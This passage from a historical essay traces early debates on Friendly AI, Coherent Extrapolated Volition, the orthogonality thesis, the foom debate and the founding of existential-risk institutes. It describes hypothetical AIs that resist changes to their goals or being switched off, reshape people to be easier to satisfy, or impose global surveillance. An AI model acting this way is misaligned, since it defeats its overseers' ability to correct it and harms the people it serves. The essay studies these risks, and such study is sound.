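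By 2006 the Foresight Institute had mostly accepted the shift in concern from accidents to deliberate misuse. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein 2006) identifies the main risk of molecular manufacturing as what people choose to make with it, including large quantities of cheap conventional weapons. Jacobstein thought terrorists might also, with considerable difficulty, build a replicator that could survive in the wild. He therefore still wanted an "immune system" against such replicators, but accepted Joy's point that somebody might turn it against what it protected.

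Few governments were focused on existential risk from nanotechnology. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* found broad agreement on only one point of nanotechnology policy, the need to investigate whether existing nanoparticles harmed health or the environment.

In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed a remedy: large, self-contained nanofactories with built-in restrictions. Many people could use these because a central authority would limit what the factories could make. The proposal resembles Drexler's from 1986, in which the leading power would hand out limited assemblers. The restrictions would stop an ordinary owner from making missiles, as long as nobody bypassed them or built an unrestricted factory. They would not stop the central authority from making any weapon it liked.

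## Friendly AI revised and disputed, 2001–2014

Phoenix and Treder's plan for nanofactories depended on trusting whoever set the restrictions. Yudkowsky faced the same problem with AI. If nobody could overrule a superintelligence, the people who wrote its goals would be choosing for everyone, and a mistake might be permanent.

By 2006 Yudkowsky had abandoned most of his first answer, *Creating Friendly AI*. He called it "a legitimate example of what not to do". Six days later, he told the computer scientist Bill Hibbard in an email that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that was correct, except perhaps a standard result about the value of information.

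### Two ways to fail

In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished two ways that Friendly AI could fail. In a philosophical failure, the designers choose the wrong goal, so people suffer even if the machine works perfectly. His example was a programmer who builds an AI to bring about communism, believing that communism will make people happy. In a technical failure, the code runs exactly as written but "does not do what you think it does".

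He illustrated technical failure with an old story about the US Army, which may be a legend. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It seemed to work, but the photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) thought technical failure was much more likely than a bad utopia, because he expected people who chose foolish goals to botch the programming too. "Mostly, they're just gonna kill ya," he wrote. He ranked three problems by difficulty. Keeping a goal fixed while an AI rewrites itself was fairly straightforward in theory, choosing a good goal was harder, and specifying any goal in a way that did not wipe out the human species was hardest.

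### The paperclip example

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) gave the best-known example of a technical failure, a hypothetical superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Nobody would want such a machine, but Bostrom thought a well-meaning team could build one by making a big mistake in its goal system.

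In the paperclip example, intelligence is separate from goals. A person clever enough to run such an enterprise would probably get bored or wonder what the paperclips were for. Bostrom argued that an artificial mind need not have the human motives behind those reactions. This separation also makes a good outcome possible, because a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its top goal and no desire to rebel.

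Greater intelligence would not correct the machine's goal. Like the AI with fixed supergoals that Yudkowsky had described in 2001, the machine would resist any change to its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips with a different one.

Bostrom used this argument to show that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, and he recommended giving AI an explicit top goal for that reason. But by the same argument, a superintelligence with bad goals would keep them, which is why Yudkowsky had wanted an AI to treat its goals as guesses. Bostrom limited the argument to minds with a clearly identified top goal, and he doubted that humans have one.

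Bostrom (2012) later named the general claim the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* states, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis concerns which minds are possible. It leaves open how likely people are to build one with a goal like making paperclips, since that depends on their methods.

Bostrom's 2003 paper also describes a philosophical failure. A superintelligence might create a world that people now think they want, but in which they have irreversibly lost something essential to a good life.

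### Smiles and smiley faces

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had a specific proposal for giving machines good goals. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected rules like Asimov's because he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to love people instead, and suggested this procedure:

1. Fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language.
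2. Engineers hard-wire the result into more powerful machines, so that human happiness rewards their behaviour and unhappiness punishes it.
3. The powerful machines learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions as values too.

Hibbard foresaw that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, so he compared the love he had in mind to that of a mother who values each child and helps where she is most needed.

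In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected on the SL4 list that an AI could satisfy these values with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would appear to work until the AI had the physical power to replace people. In the 2006 draft of his chapter, he replaced the mannequins with molecular pictures of smiley faces covering the galaxy.

Hibbard complained to Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would certainly not be fooled by a smiley. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it required an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face.

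Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way somebody wants. Any program can detect that a smiley and a smiling person are different images, but neither image contains a label for its group. In his example, an AI learns from three smiles marked "plus" and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked "minus", and at least two rules fit all fifteen examples.

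| What the AI sees | Rule 1: smiling humans | Rule 2: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|
| The three smiles in training | Plus | Plus |
| The twelve other pictures in training | Minus | Minus |
| A molecular smiley, seen only later | Minus | Plus |

A more intelligent machine would apply either rule more accurately, but its intelligence would not make it adopt the rule its programmers had in mind. The programmers also might not discover the error in time. Early on, the AI cannot fill the galaxy with smileys, so nobody has a reason to mark that outcome "minus". Once it can, a few programmers' frowns would count for little against a vast number of smileys.

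Hibbard revised his design in 2004 so that the machine would keep relearning how to recognize happiness, with people's agreement as the test. Yudkowsky thought this only shifted the problem from recognizing happiness to recognizing agreement, because the AI might build tiny speakers that played sounds of agreement.

Yudkowsky was right that a limited set of examples always fits more than one rule, so designers cannot assume that an AI will learn the rule they intended. But this is true of all learning, and children still usually work out what their parents mean by "dog". The ambiguity alone therefore does not show that an AI would probably settle on smileys.

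Hibbard gave up his proposal for another reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he still rejected the smiley argument but admitted that his AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. Yudkowsky had described a similar danger in 2001. This failure is largely philosophical, because such an AI could recognise satisfaction perfectly and pursue exactly the goal its designers had chosen.

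### Would an intelligent machine make such a stupid mistake?

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore turned Hibbard's complaint into a general attack on these stories. In his 2014 conference paper *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he called one of them "The Smiley Tiling Berserker" and objected to the strange definition of intelligence behind such arguments. His main example was an AI nanny whose programmers tell it to make people happy, and which forces everyone onto a dopamine drip. The nanny knows that people are horrified and that its reasoning can go wrong, yet it treats its conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore doubted that a mind with such a large blind spot could become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

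In another essay, *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, Loosemore also complained about people "asking for donations so they can battle nonexistent threats from AI".

Yudkowsky had answered this kind of argument before Loosemore made it. In his first reply to Hibbard, he wrote that "the AI *is* the code", so there is no separate AI to read the code, notice that it does the wrong thing, and hand it back, as people imagine. A machine that pursues smileys might fully understand that its programmers wanted something else. That knowledge would help it predict that they will try to switch it off, but would give it no reason to let them.

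Loosemore's argument works against stories in which an AI believes that people want a galaxy of smileys, but the paperclip example involves no such belief. To rule out that example, Loosemore would need to show that a machine's understanding of what people mean also determines what it tries to do. Somebody could perhaps design a machine that way, but they would have to do it on purpose, and Yudkowsky held that this is the hard part.

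### What Coherent Extrapolated Volition asks

Even an AI that reliably did what its programmers meant could cause a disaster, because they might mean the wrong thing. Yudkowsky connected the two problems in his argument with Hibbard, saying that a programmer who knew more or thought faster might want to change the labels on the original fifteen pictures. His 2004 proposal for handling this was Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV).

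His paper begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. To extrapolate somebody's volition is to work out what they would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky named four:

- *If they knew more.* Fred learns which box has the diamond.
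- *If they thought faster.* Somebody with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana spends another week on it and finds a simpler one.
- *If they were more the people they wished they were.* Fred decides to murder Steve and calls it protecting others, but he really hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified by his decision.
- *If they had grown up farther together.* People change one another's minds, so the AI should not predict what each would become alone in a padded cell.

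The AI would make these predictions for everyone alive, then look for wishes that agree. Yudkowsky used three measures of how much to trust a prediction. *Spread* is how uncertain the prediction is. *Muddle* is how much a person's wishes contradict one another, as when somebody would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, ranging from a wish they would readily agree with to one they would find incomprehensible.

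Wishes are *coherent* when many people strongly share them, with little muddle or spread, and few people strongly oppose them. Yudkowsky thought a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so this differs from a majority vote. He also wanted it to be easier to stop the AI than to make it act. If people's distant future selves valued cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should not fill the world with it, but should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake they already have.

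If people's wishes depend on decisions they have not yet made, the AI should keep their options open. If its predictions are too chaotic, it should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

### An example with conflicting wishes

Yudkowsky gave no formula, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the world has 100 people, and the AI gives each person's extrapolated wish a strength from 0 to 1, with muddled wishes scored lower. It acts only if the total strength in favour is at least five times the total against.

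The AI could offer a treatment that stops ageing. At present 45 people are in favour and 55 are against, but 50 of those against wrongly believe the treatment would cause a famine. If they knew more, they would change their minds, leaving 95 in favour and 5 against. The AI then considers two further actions.

| Possible action | Total in favour | Total against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the treatment | 95 × 0.8 = 76 | 5 × 0.8 = 4 | The AI offers it |
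| Treat even those who refuse | 60 × 0.1 = 6 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | The AI does not do this |
| Move everyone's mind into a computer | 72 or 8, equally likely | 8 or 72 | The AI waits for people to decide |

A simple vote would reject the first action by 55 to 45 and approve the second by 60 to 10, but the AI takes the first and not the second. In the third case, 90 people will eventually agree, but nobody can predict which side they will take.

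The results depend on how the AI measures strength and on the five-to-one threshold, and somebody has to choose both. Yudkowsky wanted people to be able to correct such choices. CEV was only an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what people would want in its place, which might be a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. Two days after writing his rules about coherence, he decided they might make CEV too difficult to replace, but he left them in the paper with a note that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

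### Whose wishes, and would they agree?

Bostrom had briefly made a similar suggestion in 2003, that people unsure how to value an outcome could ask a superintelligence what they would conclude after thinking about it for a very long time. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, defended CEV as a way to avoid programming any particular moral theory into a machine.

CEV still requires an initial moral choice about whose minds to extrapolate. Yudkowsky acknowledged that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". He chose all living humans, who could later vote to include chimpanzees. Chimpanzees and people not yet born would have no say in this, except through the sympathy of those already included.

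He considered giving each person a separate volition, which would prevent a majority from imposing its wishes. He rejected this because a collective system could later grant individual rights, but separate individuals could not change the rules between them. He also worried that an AI that extrapolated only a baby's own mind might turn it into something very strange, because a six-month-old has no wish to become a human adult.

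Yudkowsky's most serious doubt was about other people's characters. He imagined a case in which only 20 per cent of humanity would turn out to be kind. The other 80 per cent might allow anyone to create conscious minds on their own computers and torture them, or vote to leave the kind minority out altogether. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to write a bill of rights into the AI, because he thought that would amount to taking over the world. He also expected to get at least three rights wrong if he tried to list ten.

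Yudkowsky's possible safeguard was a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge might prevent a horror but might also block moral progress. Yudkowsky pointed out that Americans of 1800 would have found much of America in 2000 horrifying, including interracial marriage. If the judge said no, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts with different procedures, since with many more they could keep trying until they got the answer they liked.

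There might also be no common answer. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, noted that a prediction is a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and doubted that a single volition would fit them all. Yudkowsky was hopeful because he thought many disagreements come from factual mistakes, and that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. For example, Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wanted good things for everyone. His reasoning is plausible for emergencies such as a threat of extinction, but less convincing for questions on which kind and well-informed people disagree.

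If people's wishes did not cohere, CEV was supposed to shut down harmlessly. Hibbard asked how that would stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by another method. Yudkowsky's paper has no good answer, although he believed careless AI projects threatened everyone.

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel (2010) objected to the extrapolation itself. He rewrote the story of Fred and Steve so that Fred wants to marry Susie. An AI finds that Fred is attracted to her because she reminds him of his mother, predicts that a better Fred would be disgusted, and concludes that he does not really want to marry her. Goertzel thought most people would be extremely wary of a machine that reasoned like this. He argued that Fred could develop in many directions, so the result would depend on which future Freds the AI considered and how it averaged them. He also thought that even if the AI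 was right about Susie, discovering the mistake for himself was part of being Fred.

This criticism is fair, though Yudkowsky had meant CEV to set a few background rules, not to arrange people's marriages. Goertzel proposed instead that an AI look for a set of goals and beliefs that is consistent, simple, well supported by evidence and as similar as possible to those people already hold. He thought programmers could test a small version with existing tools, but admitted that his approach would preserve more of people's present faults than CEV would. The LessWrong page *Coherent Blended Volition* describes his 2012 revision, which he made because people confused the idea with simple averaging.

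### Who would authorise it?

Yudkowsky expected a small team to build the AI and didn't plan to ask humanity's permission first. He defended this with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda terrorists were programming a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a mistake. Nobody else would want them to write their own values into it. The best advice they might accept is to include everyone's values and extrapolate far enough to correct their own errors. Yudkowsky concluded that he should follow the same advice.

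This gives programmers a good reason not to favour themselves, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to let them proceed. A person can think that CEV is fair and still want a vote on whether to start it. Yudkowsky said that a CEV would have no moral authority and that he would not feel obliged to agree with it, but people who disagreed would still have to live with what it did.

Hibbard wanted elected governments to decide. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he called the institute's neglect of politics "a fundamental error". In 2005 he added that if the institute came close to success, the American government would take over the project. He cited as precedent the case of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who filed for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and found the government trying to suppress his work.

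Yudkowsky found arguments about what CEV would decide so distracting that he announced a charge for them on SL4. Members could still point out problems for free, but they had to donate $10 to the institute to speculate for 48 hours, or $1,000 to speculate until the Singularity.

### Goertzel on proof

In 2001, Yudkowsky had not looked for a mathematical proof that an AI would stay Friendly. A few years later this had become one of his main aims. Goertzel, who had held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, thought it was probably unattainable. In an October 2010 essay that IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, carried on its website, he attacked what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". This was the claim that anyone who built advanced AI without such a proof would very likely cause human extinction. He broke the argument into four premises:

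1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself too quickly for anyone to stop it.
4. If that happens to an AI without a proven design, it will probably not respect people's right to exist.

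Goertzel found the first premise plausible and doubted the others. He thought that human values were robust, because they had already changed many times, and that AI would approach the dangerous level gradually. He was more worried about malicious people using early AI.

He gave three reasons to doubt that anyone could prove a powerful AI safe. A proof applies to a mathematical model of a computer, but a real computer obeys physical laws that scientists may have misunderstood. Nobody knows how to translate "safe" or "Friendly" into a precise goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on affordable hardware would be partly unpredictable.

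The second reason is the most important because it separates the two kinds of failure. A perfect proof that an AI will pursue goal G would prevent one technical failure, a change in the goal over time, but it would not show that G was what the programmers meant or that they were right to want it. Hibbard had made a weaker objection based on Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, but the theorem does not imply that a particular statement about a particular AI is one of them.

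Goertzel proposed building limited systems, such as "artificial toddlers" and robot maids, and studying how they behaved before deciding what to do next. Engineers usually learn this way, but Yudkowsky's point about the mannequins also applies. A design may behave well only because the machine is still too weak to do anything else. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) accepted that a guarantee of friendliness was unlikely and looked for ways to improve the odds.

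### The AI Nanny

Goertzel also considered using AI to buy time. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, described a machine that would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would control large numbers of robots and watch the whole world through surveillance systems. Its programmers would give it instructions such as these:

- Do not change your goals, or rapidly change your own intelligence.
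- Prevent technologies that would stop you from doing your job.
- Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.
- Do nothing that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.
- Listen to thoughtful people who think you have misinterpreted your goals.
- Hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The proposal surprised some people, and Goertzel was uncomfortable with it, writing "I hate bosses and bureaucracies". He reasoned that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that human regulators are too slow. He thought a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that stays Friendly while it becomes vastly more intelligent. He admitted that installing a nanny would require either close cooperation between powerful governments or one group acting without permission.

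Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute disagreed about the difficulty. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI* page, they argued that making a nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel's own list supports them. To avoid what people would oppose "if they knew", the nanny has to extrapolate their wishes over a short distance, as in the case of Fred and the diamond. It also has to understand "disease" and "involuntary" as people do. The limit on self-improvement removes one problem, since the nanny's goals would not have to survive repeated redesign. But a mistake in solving the others could leave humanity under a bad ruler for 200 years, or longer if the nanny also misinterpreted the time limit.

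### Hanson's case against a runaway project

Most of Yudkowsky's fears depended on the assumption that one AI could get so far ahead that nobody could correct it. Robin Hanson challenged this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, with a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep its improvements secret until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Most investors would laugh at this plan, and Hanson wanted to know why a small team with a self-improving AI was any more credible.

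Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a lead in such an important technology, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that powerful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

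He also listed conditions that affect how far a leader can get ahead. Leads are larger when success depends on a few crucial choices, or when early winners can use their gains to win again. They are smaller when competitors buy from one another, share standards or learn one another's secrets. Hanson thought information leaks were the main reason farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier advances.

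Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output helps improve the competitor itself. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Better software did not make Engelbart's team much more intelligent, whereas an AI could redesign its own mind. He also expected AI projects with different values to share less than scientists do. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would gain more from earlier successes than human teams with good tools would.

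A simple model shows where Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed. Suppose the leader's ability grows continuously at a rate r, while rivals improve only by copying and close the remaining gap at a rate c. Their ability approaches c/(r + c) of the leader's. If the leader grows at 10 per cent a month and rivals close the gap at 20 per cent a month, they reach two thirds of its level. If self-improvement raises the leader's rate to 200 per cent a month, they reach only one eleventh. Hanson expected c to stay high enough to matter, and Yudkowsky expected r to become enormous. Engelbart's career is evidence about human teams, so it cannot settle what r would be for a machine that rewrites itself.

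If Hanson was right, a badly designed AI would face many others of similar ability, and people could learn from early technical failures, as Goertzel hoped. But the shared standards that keep rivals evenly matched could also spread the same flaw to all of them, and competition would not correct a philosophical mistake that every project made.

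## From mailing lists to research institutes, 2002–2015

Hanson and Yudkowsky were both veterans of the Extropians list, but they held their 2008 debate on Overcoming Bias, a blog that an Oxford University research institute had helped start in 2006. By 2008, transhumanists had academic jobs, wealthy donors and a book with Oxford University Press. They also began to change their terminology.

### "Existential risk" becomes a transhumanist cause

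Transhumanist organisations were the first to adopt Bostrom's term. By 2003, the World Transhumanist Association had defined existential risks in its FAQ as those that would end intelligent life or "permanently and drastically cripple its potential", and had stated that transhumanists "recognize a moral duty" to promote efforts to reduce them. Bostrom's paper had put the chance of disaster at no less than 25 per cent. The FAQ gave a figure of 20 per cent and specified that the disaster would come before people could become posthuman.

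*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg et al., 1998) predates the term "existential risk", which Bostrom introduced in 2001. Its 22 original authors included More, Leitl, den Otter and Bostrom. Later editors revised the text, and in March 2009 the board of Humanity+, as the association now called itself, adopted a version that names "reduction of existential risks" as an urgent priority. That version gives equal standing to preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering and improving human foresight, whereas maxipok would have put reducing existential risk first.

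Eric Klien, who had once planned a floating city in the Caribbean, founded the Lifeboat Foundation to work entirely on existential risk. According to the foundation's *Advisory Board* page, he had been a cryonicist since 1989 and set it up in 2002 in response to the September 11 attacks. Its mission, as reproduced in LittleSis' *Lifeboat Foundation*, includes "helping humanity survive existential risks" from genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics "as we move towards the Singularity". Joy had grouped the same three technologies together. Unlike most of the transhumanists who answered Joy, the foundation accepts that people might sometimes have to give up a technology.

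The Lifeboat Foundation's plans also came from the earlier debates. Its brochure describes space habitats much like the survival station Yudkowsky had wanted, and a "NanoShield" against ecophages, Freitas's word for replicators that eat the environment. The foundation lists more than 3,000 people on its advisory boards, including five Nobel laureates. Three won for economics, one for medicine and one for literature, so their prizes are little evidence of whether a NanoShield could work.

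### An Oxford institute

The Future of Humanity Institute gave the subject an institutional base at Oxford. Bostrom held a postdoctoral post there when James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, was planning to fund research on the future at the university. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom heard about the plan from the philosopher Julian Savulescu and made his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner. In *The Misfit Prodigy*'s version, he talked about "existential risk and transhumanism" and left Martin "blown away". If that is right, Martin knew the ideas came from transhumanism. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which funded Bostrom's institute for three years.

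One of Bostrom's first hires was Anders Sandberg, who had argued with Yudkowsky about nanotechnology on the Extropians list. Bostrom and Sandberg both rented rooms in the house of the influential moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Hanson became a research associate, and Drexler later joined the staff.

The institute's first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of human enhancement, a transhumanist subject that universities already recognised. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the three salaried researchers felt they had to write papers that other academics would understand, and sometimes worked on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". They wound down the enhancement work from about 2010, when they had come to think that catastrophic risks and AI mattered more.

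The institute's funding was small. Martin's school at Oxford gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, roughly £200,000 a year, and another £1.2 million through a technology programme that ran until 2014. According to Sandberg, the school provided 60 per cent of all funding up to 2016. The reinsurance company Amlin, which wanted research on whether insurers were all relying on the same flawed models, provided 20 per cent, and private donors gave the rest.

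### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute looked for support in Silicon Valley. On 13 May 2006, Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the first Singularity Summit, a free one-day event with Kurzweil as keynote speaker. Drexler, Peterson, More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also spoke, as did Douglas Hofstadter, one of the researchers Yudkowsky had once wanted to get the first nanocomputers.

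In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the summit's press release to the SL4 list. The release gives a question for each speaker. Bostrom's was whether superintelligence would help to "reduce or eliminate existential risks", such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. Nanotechnology was still the example of a danger, and superintelligence was a possible remedy. Yudkowsky's was how to shape the intelligence explosion for the benefit of humanity.

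The sponsors included Kurzweil's website, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, the Stanford Transhumanist Association and Clarium Capital, the hedge fund of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Thiel also moderated the event with Tyler Emerson, the Singularity Institute's executive director. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* praised Emerson for "acquiring Peter Thiel as an advisor and patron" and predicted that Thiel's name would influence other rich people. Emerson wrote in to say that this was a Stanford event and the institute was only a co-sponsor. Six years later, one paragraph of a press release credited the institute with founding the Summit, and another credited Kurzweil and Thiel.

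The next Summit lasted two days and cost $50 to attend. By 2012 the speakers included Vinge, Hanson and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, spoke in 2011 and 2012.

MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation, more than five times the $300,000 Yudkowsky had hoped for in 1999. Tallinn has given about the same amount, although the list runs to 2026 and doesn't show how much came early. Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose name includes Bostrom's term, at Cambridge University in 2012. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been the administrator of Bostrom's institute.

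### What the 2008 conference expected

On 17 July 2008, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković launched *Global Catastrophic Risks* at a conference in Oxford. Martin Rees, the president of the Royal Society, wrote the foreword. The term "global catastrophic risks" includes disasters that humanity would survive, so people who studied asteroids, pandemics or nuclear war could contribute without accepting Bostrom's definition of existential risk or wanting to become posthuman. The book also included chapters by Yudkowsky on AI and by Phoenix and Treder on nanotechnology.

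During the conference, the organisers handed out a questionnaire on the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
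| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Respondents put extinction through nanotechnology weapons at ten times the chance of extinction through a nanotechnology accident, in line with the shift in concern since Joy's essay. AI, which Bostrom had ranked fourth in 2002, now shared first place with those weapons. The median estimate for AI was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that many respondents expected a superintelligence that killed a billion people to kill everyone. For a natural pandemic, the estimate for extinction was a hundredth of the estimate for a billion deaths.

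The figures are roughly consistent. If the causes are independent, and nuclear war counts only as part of all wars, they combine to a 16 per cent chance of extinction. A 4 per cent chance from all other causes would bring the total to 19 per cent. But someone who expected armies to use nanotechnology weapons may have counted the same deaths under both those weapons and war.

The survey is weak evidence about the real danger. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people answered, and described the respondents only as participants in the conference. People who think extinction is very unlikely have little reason to attend a four-day conference on global catastrophe. Those who attended had expertise in one or two of the risks at most, and nobody had any experience of superintelligence or assemblers. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero and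 would have lowered the medians. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and mentioned several biases, including the tendency to give a higher total when a question lists the possibilities separately.

The 19 per cent figure remained in use for years despite these warnings. Bostrom cited it in a later journal article to support his statement that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the century were "fairly typical" among people who had examined the question. He added that the respondents, "mainly academic experts", might not represent experts in general. His other numerical support was the British government's Stern Review on climate change, which had assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Over a century this comes to 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5 per cent. But the review used the annual figure to discount future costs and had not tried to measure the danger.

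Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, compared several gloomy forecasts, including his own, and suggested that they might be skewed because people who think the threats are severe may be more likely to write about them. He also restated his 2002 estimate as a 25 per cent chance of disaster "in this century", although the original had no time limit.

### Existential risk without posthumans

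*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012; published in *Global Policy* in 2013), which cited the survey, was Bostrom's main revision of his concept of existential risk. It kept the central idea of extinction or a permanent loss of potential but replaced the four classes from 2002.

| 2002 | 2013 | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
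| Crunches | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
| Shrieks | Flawed realization | Humanity reaches it in a way that irreparably wastes most of the possible value |
| Whimpers | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them for good |

The categories match only approximately. Bostrom moved slow evolutionary decline, previously his main example of a whimper, to flawed realization, because a civilisation that starts out unable to prevent it is flawed from the beginning.

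The largest change was from "posthuman" to "technological maturity", by which Bostrom meant that a civilisation can produce nearly as much, and control nature nearly as well, as will ever be feasible. A world in which nobody can become posthuman is no longer hard to classify, because maturity requires only what is feasible. Readers who do not want to become posthuman can also accept the new term more easily, and some critics regard such changes as deliberate rebranding.

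The values behind the definition changed much less. Bostrom expected a mature civilisation to be able to redesign human biology, run minds on computers and settle space. He wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. He still classed a healthy, free society that stopped inventing things as a disaster, but now called it permanent stagnation.

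Bostrom offered a new argument for people who are unsure about those values. He argued that because nobody yet knows what the best future would be, people should keep their options open until they are wiser. This is a good reason to avoid extinction, whatever one thinks of transhumanism, but a less clear reason to want maximum technology, since some technologies also close off options. Bostrom himself warned that acquiring certain powers before enough wisdom might doom a civilisation.

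He also put the arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste* at the centre of the case:

1. The Earth should stay habitable for another billion years and could support at least a billion people.
2. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each.
3. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, is therefore worth 10^8 lives on average.

This is a hundred times the value of saving a million people, and it ignores space travel and minds on computers. Including them raised Bostrom's estimate to 10^52 lives. He gave this estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right and calculated the value of reducing risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. His answer was a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, but the correct product is 10^30. The error, a factor of ten billion, does not change his conclusion, which depends little on the details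 of the estimate and much more on whether a possible future life counts as much as an existing one, and whether people should act on such tiny probabilities. Bostrom acknowledged that the second question was unresolved.

To show that the idea had support outside transhumanism, he quoted Derek Parfit, his former landlord. In 1984, Parfit had asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would end human history.

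Bostrom dropped the ranked list of disasters and the case for pre-emptive strikes. He now warned that governments could use talk of speculative risks to justify "self-serving aggressive action" or to restrict civil liberties, and that doing so might increase existential risk. This answers part of the objection to his 2002 proposal.

### The Singularity Institute sells its name

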